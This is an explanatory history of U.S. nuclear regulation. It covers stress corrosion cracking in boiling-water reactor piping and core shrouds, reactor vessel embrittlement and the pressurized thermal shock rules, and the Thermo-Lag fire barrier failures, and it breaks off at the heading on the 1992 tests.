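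*Pipe Cracking in U.S. BWRs*, a history by four NRC engineers, explains how welding makes stainless steel pipes prone to cracking. Stainless steel resists corrosion because it contains more than 12 per cent chromium, which forms a thin protective oxide on the surface. Ordinary Type 304 steel, common in the original pipes, usually also contains more than 0.03 per cent carbon. As the steel beside a new weld cools slowly from about 820 to 520°C, carbon combines with chromium along the grain boundaries. This leaves less than 12 per cent chromium in the metal next to those boundaries, so it corrodes more easily. Engineers call steel in this state sensitised.

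Welding also causes the stress. The hot metal shrinks as it cools and pulls on the inside of the pipe, sometimes almost hard enough to stretch it permanently. The third condition is corrosive water. Radiation in the core splits some of the reactor's water into hydrogen and oxygen, so BWR water typically contained about 200 parts per billion of dissolved oxygen. Sulphates and chlorides from leaking condensers made it more corrosive. An ordinary weld in an ordinary BWR could therefore meet all three conditions. Most plants had between 80 and 120 welds just in their large recirculation pipes, which carry water out of the reactor vessel, through pumps and back.

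### From small pipes to large ones

The first sign was a leak from a 6-inch pipe at Dresden 1 in Illinois in December 1965. By September 1974 owners had found cracks at six American BWRs, all in pipes no more than 8 inches across. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), engineers believed after each early case that better control of welding, contaminants and design had largely solved the problem. Late in 1974 several more cracks appeared, some in 10-inch pipes that supply emergency water to the core, and the NRC set up a study group in January 1975. In July 1977 it published guidance, NUREG-0313, which recommended resistant materials or, failing that, extra inspections. The staff thought it extremely unlikely that a crack would grow far enough to be a significant hazard.

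A leak at the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa in June 1978 made that harder to believe. About 3 gallons of water a minute escaped for roughly three days before workers found the source, one of eight short pieces that joined pipes to the reactor vessel. All eight had cracked almost the whole way round, typically through 50 to 75 per cent of the wall. A deep crack all the way round can badly weaken a pipe without letting any water through, so engineers could not rely on a cracked pipe to leak long before it broke, as they had hoped.

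In March 1982, leaks appeared at two 28-inch connections at Nine Mile Point 1 in New York. *Issue 86: Long Range Plan for Dealing with Stress Corrosion Cracking in BWR Piping*, an NRC document, identifies this as the first known American case of such cracking in pipes wider than 10 inches. Inspectors checked 62 of the plant's 76 recirculation welds and found cracks in 53. In October, the NRC issued a bulletin telling plants with shutdowns scheduled by the end of January to inspect a sample of their large welds. Five of the first seven plants inspected had cracks. A second bulletin, in March 1983, covered the remaining plants, and in August the NRC ordered five of them to inspect as soon as practical.

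The NRC also doubted the inspectors' reliability, because trials had shown that ultrasonic testing often missed these cracks and measured them inaccurately. It required each inspection team to find at least four of the five cracks in five pieces of pipe from Nine Mile Point. A team that normally found only 60 per cent of cracks would still pass this test about one time in three. In 1984 the NRC, the owners and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) agreed on a fuller programme, and after that only people qualified at EPRI's centre in North Carolina could make these inspections.

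Inspection results varied widely between plants. Inspectors found cracks in 33 of 58 recirculation welds at Vermont Yankee and 6 of 106 at Monticello in Minnesota. At Oyster Creek in New Jersey, which had the same early model of reactor as Nine Mile Point 1, they checked 31 of 80 welds and found no cracks. In Generic Letter 84-11, *Inspections of BWR Stainless Steel Piping* (1984), NRC staff conceded that neither carbon content nor a standard stress index predicted the cracking well. They declared the problem generic to all BWRs and told owners to choose welds for inspection mainly by where cracks had already appeared. An owner could leave a cracked weld unrepaired only if the weld would stay within the limits with a crack twice the reported size.

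### Removing one condition at a time

Generic Letter 88-01 replaced these short-term measures in January 1988. Its technical basis was a new edition of NUREG-0313 by Hazelton and Koo (1988), *Technical Report on Material Selection and Processing Guidelines*. Owners had 180 days to state their plans under oath and could choose among remedies that each dealt with a different condition.

The NRC staff considered replacing the pipes the surest remedy. Steel with no more than 0.035 per cent carbon has too little carbon to tie up much chromium, so welding does not sensitise it. At Pilgrim in Massachusetts, the owner found cracks in four of the first seven welds it inspected, then stopped inspecting and replaced the pipes. By late 1999 nine plants had replaced all their recirculation pipes and three had replaced part of them.

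Other owners kept the old pipes and changed the stress in them. In one method, workers heat the outside of the pipe with electric coils while the inside stays cooler. Once the whole pipe has cooled, its inner surface is in compression, which tends to keep cracks closed. In another, hydraulic rings squeeze the pipe beside the weld. Contractors had squeezed 532 welds at 12 plants by 1990, with no reported cracks afterwards. Inspectors did find small cracks in a few heat-treated welds. Either earlier inspections had missed them or the heating had not worked on joints with awkward shapes.

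Changing the water chemistry can protect many welds at once. Operators inject hydrogen, which combines with the dissolved oxygen. Tests at two Swedish plants and Dresden 2 showed that cutting oxygen from 200 to about 20 parts per billion could stop cracks growing. But the hydrogen also causes more radioactive nitrogen to pass into the steam, raising radiation around the steam system by up to eight times. Plants later began adding noble metals. EPRI Journal describes a version in which operators inject a platinum compound into the feedwater. Platinum on the metal surfaces helps hydrogen and oxygen combine there, so plants need much less hydrogen. Purer water alone is a weaker remedy because it hardly changes the chemistry deep inside an existing crack.

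A weld overlay reinforces a cracked pipe without removing the crack. Workers build up a band of crack-resistant weld metal around the outside of the pipe, normally thick enough to carry the load even if the crack extends through the wall and all the way around the pipe. Overlays became the usual repair because they were quick, and many plants still had them in 1999.

The generic letter then set inspections by the condition of each weld:

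| Category | Weld | Inspection |
|---|---|---|
| A | Resistant material | 25 per cent every 10 years |
| B | Susceptible, stress relieved within two years of start-up | 50 per cent every 10 years |
| C | Susceptible, stress relieved later | All within two refuelling cycles, then all every 10 years |
| D | Susceptible, no stress relief | All every two refuelling cycles |
| E | Cracked, with an overlay or stress relief | Half at the next refuelling, then all every two cycles |
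| F | Cracked, with inadequate or no repair | All at every refuelling |
| G | Susceptible, not yet inspected | All at the next refuelling |

Owners had a good reason to act without an order, because inspections lengthen shutdowns and expose workers to radiation. An owner who relieved the stress in an uncracked weld could eventually inspect it once every ten years instead of at every second refuelling.

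To decide how long a cracked weld could wait, engineers used a formula for its growth:

growth in inches per hour = 3.59 × 10⁻⁸ × K^2.161

K, the stress intensity, measures how hard the load pulls at the crack's tip. It rises with the stress and usually with the crack's depth. At a K of 20, in the units the formula uses, a crack deepens by about 0.2 inches a year. At 40 it deepens by about 0.9 inches, so a modest error in the stress can make the forecast of crack growth badly wrong. The NRC chose cautious values partly for that reason.

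An NRC study group proposed that plants shut down when unexplained leakage reached 3 gallons a minute instead of 5. The staff kept the limit at 5 because they could not justify the change under the backfit rule, although the leak at Duane Arnold had been only about 3 gallons a minute. They did ask plants to shut down if leakage rose by more than 2 gallons a minute within a day, which would catch a similar leak if it grew quickly.

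By 1999 owners were reporting very few new pipe cracks. A report for SKI, then Sweden's nuclear regulator, had also found a substantial reduction in the years up to 1991. No one can tell from the fleet's record how much each remedy contributed, because owners used several at once and had already repaired the most vulnerable welds.

### Cracks inside the vessel

The core shroud is a stainless steel cylinder, usually 1.5 to 2 inches thick, that surrounds the core inside the reactor vessel. It directs water through the fuel and keeps the fuel aligned so that control rods can enter. In most American BWRs it also helps hold emergency water around the core after a pipe break. Its welds are vulnerable for the same reasons as the pipe welds.

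General Electric reported cracks in the shroud of a foreign reactor in 1990 and advised owners to look for similar ones. In July 1993, inspectors at Brunswick 1 in North Carolina found a crack that might run almost all the way around the shroud and be more than 1.4 inches deep, according to the NRC's *Status Report*. General Electric calculated that the shroud could last another operating cycle, but the owner clamped it.

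In April 1994 the BWR owners' group advised its members to concentrate on the upper welds. A General Electric analysis for the group, included in the papers of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, drew on cracks at only six reactors, three of them American. That spring, inspectors at Dresden 3 and Quad Cities 1, both in Illinois, found cracks all the way around a lower weld, where the group's guidance gave no reason to expect them.

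Whether operators could detect a broken weld depended on its location. If an upper weld separated completely, the top of the shroud would lift slightly, and operators should notice that the reactor's power no longer matched its water flow. If a lower weld separated, the weight above could hold the gap almost closed and hide the break. A large pipe rupture might then shift the shroud, obstruct the control rods and let emergency water escape.

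Commonwealth Edison, which owned both plants, wanted to run them for 24 months while it prepared a repair. The NRC staff assumed the cracks were 1.3 inches deep and growing by 0.00005 inches an hour, or about 0.44 inches a year. They allowed 15 months of operation, in which the cracks would deepen by about 0.55 inches at that rate.

On 25 July 1994 the NRC issued *Intergranular Stress Corrosion Cracking of Core Shrouds in Boiling Water Reactors*, better known as Generic Letter 94-03. It asked owners to inspect their shrouds by the next refuelling and to explain within 30 days why their reactors could safely run until then. The staff saw no need for immediate shutdowns, because serious harm would require both a very severe crack and the rupture of a large pipe, which had never happened at an operating plant. In practice the letter worked much like a bulletin. The staff skipped public comment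 because the matter was urgent, and avoided a full backfit analysis by treating the request as a check on compliance.

Every owner had replied by early September, and the NRC accepted all their cases for continued operation. By September 1995 owners had repaired at least nine shrouds, using designs meant to hold the shroud together even if its horizontal welds failed. No American inspection had found a crack that ran all the way around a shroud and all the way through its wall. Nuclear Engineering International later reported that owners were finding more cracks in internal parts largely because they inspected more often, in more places and with better methods. Much of the damage had probably been there for some time.

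### The BWR Vessel and Internals Project

Utility executives founded the BWR Vessel and Internals Project in June 1994, a month before the generic letter. Its members, who include all American BWR owners and most foreign ones, pay for the work, and EPRI manages it. Rick Libra of the utility Exelon, then the project's chairman, recounted its history when he asked the NRC for free reviews. His *Request for Exemption of NRC Review Fees* (Libra, 2008) explained that neither NRC rules nor the engineering code for pressure equipment required inspections of most parts inside a BWR vessel. The project wrote guidelines to fill that gap.

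Members share their inspection results, and the project's engineers use them to draft guidelines on which welds to inspect, how often, what size of crack is acceptable and how to repair larger ones. The NRC staff question each draft and publish an evaluation of it. In 1997 the owners committed in writing to follow the guidelines. Under EPRI's *BWRVIP-94, Revision 4* (2020), American members must have a programme for the vessel and its internal parts, while the other elements have the lower status of "needed". An owner that departs from a guideline must record the technical reasons, get approval from its executives, and inform the project and the NRC. Since 2001 the project has asked the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to check how well plants apply the guidelines.

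The NRC's review has changed the project's proposals. In its first shroud guidelines, in September 1994, the project asked owners to inspect only enough of each weld to show that sufficient sound metal remained. The NRC staff called this too narrow, and in April 1995 the project recommended inspecting every accessible part of the horizontal welds at the most susceptible plants. The project later proposed a revised inspection schedule for pipes. Papers of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards show that the staff accepted it with changes but refused to let owners use the project's numerical measure of how much hydrogen slowed cracking.

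The project produced its first guidelines in under three months, and the NRC could hardly have written rules that fast. A single owner could not have collected the same evidence either, since a crack at Dresden can change what inspectors look for at every other plant. The NRC praised the project's record in 1997 and later held it up as a model for owners of pressurized-water reactors. Most of this praise comes from Libra's account, which was meant to win free reviews, but in its own history the NRC also judges the wider effort against pipe cracking effective.

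People outside the project were less sure about relying on voluntary action. One question at a public meeting on industry initiatives was what would happen if licensees started to back out (NRC, 1999). The owners' written commitments are only a partial answer, because a promise made by letter does not bind an owner as a licence condition does. To enforce a commitment, the NRC would first have to issue an order, change the licence or write a rule, and justify that step under the backfit rule or one of its exceptions. Under the project's own procedure, an owner that departs from a guideline only has to tell the NRC. The NRC eventually dropped a wider policy on voluntary initiatives after critics objected that the agency might enforce voluntary programmes without the protections of the backfit rule. It kept working with the BWR owners, and Libra wrote that the issue had caused no trouble in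 that work.

Outsiders also have difficulty checking the technical case. The public edition of the shroud guidelines, EPRI's *BWRVIP-76NP-A* (2009), omits proprietary information, and the full report is available only under licence from EPRI. The NRC can examine the missing data, but an independent engineer or a plant's neighbours generally can't. Some of this secrecy is avoidable. The NRC's *Acceptance for Referencing of EPRI Proprietary Report TR-113596* records that the project gave the NRC an expanded public version of its reactor vessel guidelines when owners wanted to use them in licence renewals.

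The guidelines now support licences that let reactors run for up to 80 years. EPRI's *XI.M9 (NUREG-2191 R0)* reproduces the NRC's model programme for managing ageing inside BWR vessels, which relies on the project's guidelines where the NRC staff have approved them. An owner who adopts the programme in a renewal application makes the guidelines part of the case for the new licence, which makes them harder to abandon than an ordinary industry promise. In September 2025 the NRC restored the 80-year expiry dates for the two Peach Bottom reactors in Pennsylvania, after withdrawing them because the environmental review was incomplete. By then its staff had finished their safety evaluations for 80-year operation at Browns Ferry in Alabama and at Dresden 2 and 3.

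## What was done about reactor vessels that grow brittle with age?

Owners can replace cracked pipes and worn steam generators, but not the reactor vessel, which EPRI Journal's *Neutron embrittlement* calls the only nonreplaceable component in a nuclear plant. Neutrons from the core slowly make the vessel's steel more brittle. Engineers can forecast this damage decades ahead, which they could not do for the cracks in tubes and pipes. A wrong forecast could be very serious, because no emergency pump can keep the core covered if the vessel splits open.

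### Cold water in a hot vessel

Steel stretches before it breaks when warm but can snap when cold. Engineers treat it as brittle below a point called the reference temperature. For a new vessel, this is often below 0°F, far below the vessel's operating temperature of well over 500°F.

The margin shrinks with use because fast neutrons knock atoms in the steel out of place, and copper atoms then gather in tiny clusters that make it harder for the steel to stretch. Many older welds contain a lot of copper because manufacturers coated the welding wire with it to prevent rust. These welds can become brittle much faster than low-copper steel.

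An embrittled vessel is still tough while it is hot. The danger is pressurized thermal shock, in which cold water reaches the vessel wall while the pressure inside is high. The inner surface cools, but the hot metal behind it keeps it from shrinking freely. This puts the surface in tension, and the pressure adds to that tension. A small surface crack will grow if the stress intensity at its tip exceeds the toughness of the steel there. The crack may stop when it reaches warmer, less irradiated steel deeper in the wall, or it may go all the way through.

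The NRC staff's draft evaluation (1982) explains why this concerns only pressurized-water reactors. In a boiling-water reactor, sudden cooling condenses steam, which lowers the pressure. The vessel wall is also thinner and receives fewer neutrons.

### Rancho Seco, 1978

On 20 March 1978 an operator at Rancho Seco, a Babcock & Wilcox plant near Sacramento, dropped a light bulb into the control panel and short-circuited the power supply to many of the instruments. Most of the control room readings failed or became unreliable. The automatic control system, acting on false signals, cut the flow of water to the steam generators, and the reactor shut down. The system then let water back into one steam generator, which cooled the reactor quickly. Reactor pressure dropped far enough to start the emergency pumps, which raised it back to about 2,000 pounds per square inch.

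For an hour and ten minutes, the operators had no instruments they could trust. They kept the water flowing and the pressure high, which was reasonable if their main fear was an overheated core. The cooling water fell from 582°F to about 285°F in little more than an hour.

The vessel was only a few years old and survived. On 26 February 1980, a short circuit in the same kind of power supply opened a relief valve at Crystal River 3 in Florida, another Babcock & Wilcox reactor. The emergency pumps again raised the pressure while the reactor cooled. Rancho Seco lost power to its control system and overcooled again on 26 December 1985 (NRC, *Loss of Integrated Control System Power and Overcooling Transient at Rancho Seco*).

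An older vessel would have been much less certain to survive. An NRC memorandum (Novak 1981, *Board Notification*) reported preliminary calculations from Oak Ridge National Laboratory predicting that the vessel at Oconee 1 in South Carolina would fail in an event like the one at Rancho Seco. The researchers suspected their model was too pessimistic.

In August 1981 the NRC asked the owners of eight plants with older vessels for details. Many sent accident analyses like those they had prepared for their licences. These made cautious assumptions about fuel overheating, and the staff found them of little use for judging how badly the vessel might be overcooled. According to the NRC's *Item A-49*, the agency classed the matter as an unresolved safety issue in December 1981 and approved a rule in July 1985.

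### The limit and the formula

To choose a limit, the staff collected 32 past cooling events and concentrated on the eight in which the water had cooled to 350°F or less. Those eight amounted to roughly one every 40 reactor-years. For each event, the staff calculated how brittle a vessel would have to be for an assumed crack to grow. Westinghouse objected that one of the eight, at Robinson in South Carolina in 1970, had happened during a test before the reactor had any fuel. The staff agreed that including it was cautious but said leaving it out would not change their conclusion.

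The rule, 10 CFR 50.61, is in eCFR's *Fracture toughness requirements for protection against pressurized thermal shock events*. The owner of a pressurized-water reactor must calculate the reference temperature of each weld, plate and forging around the core as it will be on the day the licence expires:

reference temperature = initial value + margin + shift

shift = chemistry factor × f^(0.28 − 0.10 log f)

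The chemistry factor comes from a table and rises with the steel's copper and nickel content. The variable f is the neutron dose at the inner surface, in units of 10¹⁹ fast neutrons per square centimetre, and the logarithm is to base 10. The margin covers uncertainty in the inputs and the formula.

The limit is 270°F for plates, forgings and axial welds, which run along the length of the vessel. It is 300°F for circumferential welds, which run around the vessel, because a long crack in that direction is under less stress and usually stops sooner.

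A hypothetical weld has an initial reference temperature of −20°F, a margin of 56°F and a chemistry factor of 150°F, which corresponds to about 0.16 per cent copper and 0.6 per cent nickel. If f is 2, the exponent is 0.28 − 0.10 × 0.301, or about 0.25, and 2 to that power is 1.19. Multiplying this by the chemistry factor gives a shift of 178°F. Adding the shift and the margin to the initial value gives a reference temperature of about 214°F, well below either limit. The other rows change one input at a time.

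| Case | Shift | Margin | Reference temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weld as described | 178°F | 56°F | 214°F |
| Reliable tests on the plant's own steel confirm the chemistry factor | 178°F | 28°F | 186°F |
| The neutron dose doubles, so f is 4 | 203°F | 56°F | 239°F |
| The owner has no usable data on the weld's composition | 323°F | 56°F | 359°F |

An owner who doesn't know the weld's copper and nickel content has to assume 0.35 per cent copper and 1 per cent nickel, which raises the chemistry factor to 272°F. That assumption raises the predicted embrittlement far more than doubling the neutron dose would.

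If a vessel is forecast to exceed the limit, the owner must first do whatever is reasonably practicable to reduce the flow of neutrons to the vessel wall. If that isn't enough, the owner must submit a safety analysis at least three years before the vessel reaches the limit, and the NRC may then allow the reactor to keep running past it.

### Test pieces and shared data

Owners check the forecast of embrittlement with surveillance capsules, containers of sample steel hung inside the vessel. Most capsules sit closer to the core than the vessel wall does, so the samples become brittle sooner. Every few years, workers remove a capsule and send it to a laboratory. The laboratory breaks the small steel bars inside with a swinging hammer at different temperatures to see how far the temperature range in which the steel is brittle has shifted.

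A plant's capsules don't always contain samples of its worst weld, but another plant's capsules might, because manufacturers used wire from one batch, known as a heat, in several vessels. The rule therefore bases the estimate of a weld's composition on measurements of welds made with wire from the same heat, in any vessel. This is why the owner of Palisades could use test results from Robinson and Indian Point.

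Yankee Rowe, a small plant in Massachusetts that had run since 1960, lacked such data. Its owner wanted it to be the first pressurized-water reactor to renew its licence, and the NRC began to look closely at the vessel. Nobody knew how much copper some of the welds contained. The owner had stopped testing capsules in the 1960s, and the vessel ran cooler than most, which makes neutron damage worse. The owner shut the plant in October 1991, after NRC staff recommended it, and announced in February 1992 that it would not reopen. Nobody established that the vessel was unsafe. To find out, the owner would have had to pay for tests and analysis on a plant that produced less than 200 megawatts.

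Two days after that announcement, the NRC issued Generic Letter 92-01, which required the owners of other reactors to explain how they met the rules on vessel toughness and surveillance. In a 1995 supplement, the agency asked them to look for any relevant data they had missed, including data held by other companies. The NRC put the answers in a database so engineers could compare vessels by the wire in their welds.

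Palisades had shown why the second search was necessary. Its owner tested welds from the plant's retired steam generators, made with the same wire as the vessel's welds, and the results were worse than the values it had been using. The vessel was now expected to reach the limit several years earlier.

### Slowing or reversing the damage

The simplest remedy is to rearrange the fuel. Operators put partly used assemblies, which produce fewer neutrons than fresh ones, at the edge of the core, and some also replace a few fuel rods with steel ones. These changes help most when made early. If the hypothetical weld would otherwise reach f = 4 by the end of its licence, halving the flow of neutrons from the first day would leave it at f = 2 and lower the final reference temperature by 25°F. If the owner waited until f reached 2, the same change would lower the final temperature by only about 10°F.

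Annealing can undo much of the damage. Workers remove the fuel and internal parts, then heat the vessel wall to roughly 850°F for about a week, which breaks up many of the clusters that neutrons have formed. Operators of Soviet-designed reactors have annealed more than a dozen vessels. The American rule allows annealing. The owner of Palisades planned it in the 1990s but dropped the plan after a new estimate of the neutron dose gave the plant more time. The US Army annealed the vessel of a small plant at Fort Greely, Alaska, in 1967, but no commercial American plant has annealed its vessel.

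### A new limit in 2010

In 1999 the NRC began to recalculate the risk by modelling three plants, Oconee 1, Beaver Valley 1 and Palisades, and estimating how often a cooling event would drive a crack through the vessel wall. Its researchers had much better information than the staff had in 1982. Laboratories had cut up welds from unused vessels and found that most flaws were small and buried inside the metal, where thermal shock does less harm than at the surface. The researchers also assumed that operators would end some events in time.

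A study of the risk found it to be much lower than the old limits implied. The NRC's *Alternate fracture toughness requirements for protection against pressurized thermal shock events* (2010) called the analysis behind those limits "unnecessarily conservative" and offered owners of existing plants an alternative rule, 10 CFR 50.61a. The rule is meant to keep the chance of a crack through the vessel wall below one in a million per reactor-year. Its calculation adds no separate margin because the risk study had already allowed for uncertainty. Owners who use the rule must inspect the vessel's welds to check that their flaws match the study's assumptions, and compare the forecast of embrittlement with capsule results.

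Palisades needed the alternative because its vessel would have reached the old rule's limit in 2017, while its licence runs until 2031. The NRC approved the switch in 2015. The vessel received no more neutrons after the reactor shut down in May 2022, which gives it an advantage over the plant's steam generator tubes, whose condition worsened at some point before the planned restart.

### Learning or erosion?

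There is a good case that the NRC changed its limits because it had better evidence. The old limits were based on eight events and on estimates of vessel failure that the staff called "very approximate". The staff had assumed the cracks were on the surface because they didn't know where the real ones were. They also ignored warm prestressing, in which steel loaded while warm resists cracking as it cools, because they could not be sure how the pressure would vary. Researchers later measured the flaws, so it would have been odd to keep limits based on assumptions about them.

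The argument that the standard eroded is that the NRC reopened the question as some vessels approached the limit. The owners of those vessels had a strong reason to look for assumptions that were too strict, and nobody had as strong a reason to look for ones that were too lenient. At least one was too lenient, because the formula for the shift, which also appears in NRC guidance from 1988, underestimates embrittlement at high neutron doses.

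The formula's predicted shift levels off as f rises, which is a sign of the problem. For the hypothetical weld, doubling f from 1 to 2 adds 28°F to the shift, from 2 to 4 adds 25°F, and from 4 to 8 adds only 19°F. Above f = 25, the formula predicts that the steel would become tougher again. The NRC described the flattening as "non-physical" in slides included in the papers of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards.

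Rudland, Hiser and colleagues (2022) found in *Impacts of Embrittlement on Reactor Pressure Vessel Integrity from a Risk-Informed Perspective* that the underestimate begins at about f = 3 and is statistically significant at f = 6. Within 80 years of operation, 60 per cent of American pressurized-water reactors will pass f = 3 and 25 per cent will pass f = 6. Because the error is in the formula, it affects every plant that uses it, and checking a plant's arithmetic would not reveal it.

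Testing the capsules could reveal the error, but many owners have postponed it. The standard lets an owner schedule the last test according to the neutron dose expected by the end of the licence, so each licence extension can delay the test. Some owners plan one more test, at the dose their vessel will reach after 80 years, regardless of how long ago they did the last one. Current rules don't require this additional test.

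Rudland and colleagues, who work for the NRC, examined about 200 materials from 21 plants and concluded that the danger was still small. At every plant, the estimated chance of thermal shock driving a crack through the wall was less than a tenth of the one-in-a-million limit. They used the methods developed for the 2010 rule, so their result isn't independent evidence that those methods are right. They also acknowledged large uncertainties and warned that missing tests could erode safety margins further. The NRC had separately reviewed several other recent concerns about vessels, such as carbon-rich zones in large forgings. The staff didn't expect their combined effect to change the overall conclusion, but thought it might matter at particular plants.

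The 2010 rule looks mostly like learning, because it replaced guesses with measurements and requires owners who use it to make further measurements that could prove the forecast wrong. Postponing capsule tests is closer to erosion, because owners keep relying on the forecast while they delay testing it.

The NRC has been slow to correct the formula. Its staff measured the error in 2019 and proposed a rule in March 2022, but the commissioners did not approve the work until 15 July 2025, according to *Reactor Pressure Vessel Embrittlement Rulemaking* (Poehler, 2026). This delay alone doesn't prove a bias towards leniency, since the research behind the 2010 relaxation took about as long. *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-22-0019* supported a new rule limited to the affected vessels, with capsule tests timed to suit how long each plant will run. The commissioners also told the staff to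 explore whether AI could analyse existing embrittlement data to supplement future samples.

### Licences for 100 years

In July 2026 the NRC proposed to let renewed licences run for up to 40 years instead of 20. According to Patel, the agency cited experience showing that owners are "effectively detecting and resolving aging issues in a timely manner". It also argued that Congress had originally limited licences to 40 years for antitrust and financial reasons, not for safety. Chairman Nieh said the change opens a path to 100 years of operation, according to Nuclear News' *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC* (2026).

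Embrittlement is least well understood at the high neutron doses that matter for aging vessels. Rudland and colleagues expect half of American pressurized-water reactors to pass 6 × 10^19 neutrons per square centimetre within 100 years of operation, twice the share at 80 years. Owners track embrittlement by testing capsules of steel samples kept inside the vessel. If they can still schedule the last capsule test according to when the licence ends, a 40-year renewal could also delay that test longer than a 20-year one.

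A single 40-year license renewal would reveal an embrittlement problem sooner than two 20-year renewals, because an owner who requests a new expiry date must recalculate the vessel's reference temperature for that date. But under 10 CFR 50.61, the owner would use a formula that underestimates embrittlement at high doses.

It would therefore make sense to correct the formula before finishing the rule on renewals, but the NRC seems likely to finish the renewal rule first. Nuclear News' *NRC shares more on reactor licensing proposed rule at virtual Q&A* (2026) gave December as the expected date for the final renewal rule. According to the NRC's *RPV Embrittlement and Surveillance for Long-Term Operation* (2026), the embrittlement rule had no schedule in June, and the agency was still planning a meeting for 17 November to discuss possible approaches. Until the new embrittlement rule exists, the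 NRC's main chance to ask for better vessel data is its review of each renewal application, which it aims to finish in a year. In 2026 it approved a second renewal within that time for Robinson, where three of the eight events behind the original limit took place.

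## Why did Thermo-Lag fire barriers fail at so many plants?

Thermo-Lag 330-1, a covering meant to protect electrical cables from fire, was often inadequate from the day it was installed, whereas steam generator tubes, pipes and reactor vessels deteriorated in use. Dozens of plants used Thermo-Lag, and their owners relied largely on the manufacturer's test reports for evidence that it worked.

### From Browns Ferry to fire ratings

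On 22 March 1975 a worker at Browns Ferry, a plant in Alabama with boiling-water reactors, used a candle to look for air leaks where cables passed through a wall. The flame set fire to the foam around the cables. The fire burned for about seven hours and damaged more than 1,600 cables. Unit 1 lost its emergency core cooling systems, and its operators used pumps intended for other purposes to keep the fuel covered with water. The plant had back-up equipment, but many of its cables ran close to those of the primary equipment.

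The NRC first responded with guidance. When several owners refused to adopt parts of it, the agency wrote a rule, Appendix R, which took effect in February 1981. According to *Final Report of the Special Review Team* (Miraglia, Plisco and West, 1992), the rule aims to ensure that at least one means of shutting the reactor down safely still works after a fire anywhere in the plant. If duplicate cables share a room, the owner can separate them with a three-hour fire barrier, or wrap one set in a one-hour barrier and install fire detectors and an automatic extinguishing system, such as sprinklers.

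To rate a barrier, a laboratory exposes a sample to a furnace that reaches about 1,700°F after an hour. The side away from the fire may warm by no more than 250°F, in practice to about 325°F, which is below the roughly 450°F at which cables begin to degrade. The laboratory also sprays the sample with a fire hose to see whether it holds together. The sample must match what workers will build at the plant, because thickness, width, fasteners and the method of sealing joints can change how long a barrier lasts.

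### How Thermo-Lag won approval

Thermal Science, a St Louis company, began selling Thermo-Lag to nuclear plants in the early 1980s. Part of the material turns to gas when heated, which absorbs some of the fire's energy. Seventy-nine plants installed it, according to the Associated Press' *Nuclear Agency Imposes Huge Fine*. Monticello used it on two conduits, the metal tubes that carry cables, while Comanche Peak in Texas installed more than 20,000 square feet in one unit.

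Miraglia and colleagues, who investigated Thermo-Lag for the NRC, found 49 reports of fire tests on it. The agency's staff had reviewed four of them while licensing plants. They accepted the first, a one-hour test for Comanche Peak, in 1981. The owner of Susquehanna in Pennsylvania then wanted to rely on the same test for a barrier without the fibreglass reinforcement. The staff asked for new evidence and rejected a "simulated" test by the manufacturer. In a proper laboratory test, the conduits passed but the cable trays, open racks that carry many cables, got too hot, so the staff approved the design only for conduits. The staff accepted the fourth report, on a three-hour test at the manufacturer's own facility, for WNP-2 in Washington State.

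The staff found a weak barrier at Susquehanna because they insisted on a test of the actual design, which they did not do for most other plants. All three reports they accepted dealt with Thermo-Lag sprayed into place, but most plants used prefabricated panels and conduit sections, which workers cut to size, fastened with steel wire or bands, and sealed with a paste. Miraglia and colleagues found no sign that the staff had reviewed any test of barriers built this way.

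### Warnings at two plants

In 1987 NRC inspectors found that workers at WNP-2 had applied Thermo-Lag improperly and in untested arrangements. Preliminary tests by the plant's owner suggested that the one-hour barriers might last only 32 to 50 minutes. The owner replaced some barriers and retested others, and the issue was treated as a problem at one plant.

The more serious warning came from River Bend in Louisiana. Its owner, Gulf States Utilities, reported faulty installation in April 1989 and commissioned a three-hour test that October. A 30-inch-wide tray got too hot within 60 minutes and collapsed in less than 90. The company told the NRC in December, but the agency did not notify other plants of the failure until August 1991, nearly 20 months later. By then the NRC had also received allegations about the material and set up the review team.

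Thermal Science called the test invalid. The tray's support was covered partly with Thermo-Lag and partly with a different material, and the company argued that fire had entered where the two met. The review team checked the temperature readings and found that a sensor nearer the joint had shown no sign of furnace gases when one farther away overheated. The team thought the company's explanation was possible, but concluded that the Thermo-Lag around the tray had failed by itself.

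### Dozens of approvals, one check

Of the 49 tests, 28 took place at the manufacturer's facility and involved a local firm, Industrial Testing Laboratories. According to Travers (1999), in *EA-95-009*, Thermal Science's president, Rubin Feldman, told NRC staff in October 1991 that the firm's role was "as independent as you can make it". Two months later, inspectors found that Thermal Science had built the samples, run the tests and written the reports. The laboratory's representative had watched the data being collected but had done little to check the reports.

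The samples were also a poor match for what plants had built. The laboratory's trays were 6 or 12 inches wide, while trays at the plants were up to 36 inches wide. One three-hour wall test used a sample measuring 3 feet by 3 feet, although the standard required at least 100 square feet. Thermal Science said the material needed 30 days to cure, but it tested one sample after 16.

Each owner was responsible for deciding whether Thermo-Lag suited its plant, so the product appeared to have passed dozens of separate reviews. Reviews, like back-up pumps, add much protection only if they are unlikely to fail together. If ten engineers rely on the same report of a test that missed a weakness, all ten are likely to miss it too.

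Some of the problems were visible in the test reports. The NRC's *Thermo-Lag 330-1 Fire Barriers* (1992), better known as Generic Letter 92-08, notes that the reports lacked dimensioned drawings and that most of the tested arrangements were unlike those in the plants. An owner could have discovered this by comparing the reports with its own barriers. Presumably the laboratory's name and the NRC's early approvals made a closer look seem unnecessary.

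Owners also relied on the manufacturer to tell them how much to reduce the current in wrapped cables. A fire barrier traps the heat that cables produce, and cables that run too hot age faster, so engineers have to limit the current. Between 1981 and 1985, Thermal Science supplied reports giving reductions of about 5 to 12 per cent for trays in one-hour barriers. In 1986 it announced a figure of 28 per cent from tests at Underwriters Laboratories. The laboratory also ran a longer version of the baseline test, which raised the figure to 36 per cent, but Thermal Science did not pass this result on to the NRC or the owners. The test arrangements differed, so the figures are not strictly comparable. Still, a cable that could carry 100 amps unwrapped would be limited to about 88 amps under the highest of the early figures and 64 under the last.

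Industrial Testing Laboratories and its president, Allan Siegel, pleaded guilty in March 1994 to five counts of making false statements or helping to make them. A federal jury acquitted Thermal Science and Feldman of all charges on 1 August 1995 (NRC 1995), but the trial did not settle whether the barriers worked. In May 1999 the NRC ordered Thermal Science to pay a civil penalty of $900,000 for nine violations involving inaccurate or incomplete statements. The company denied all nine and argued that the agency could not fine a company that held no licence.

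### The tests of 1992

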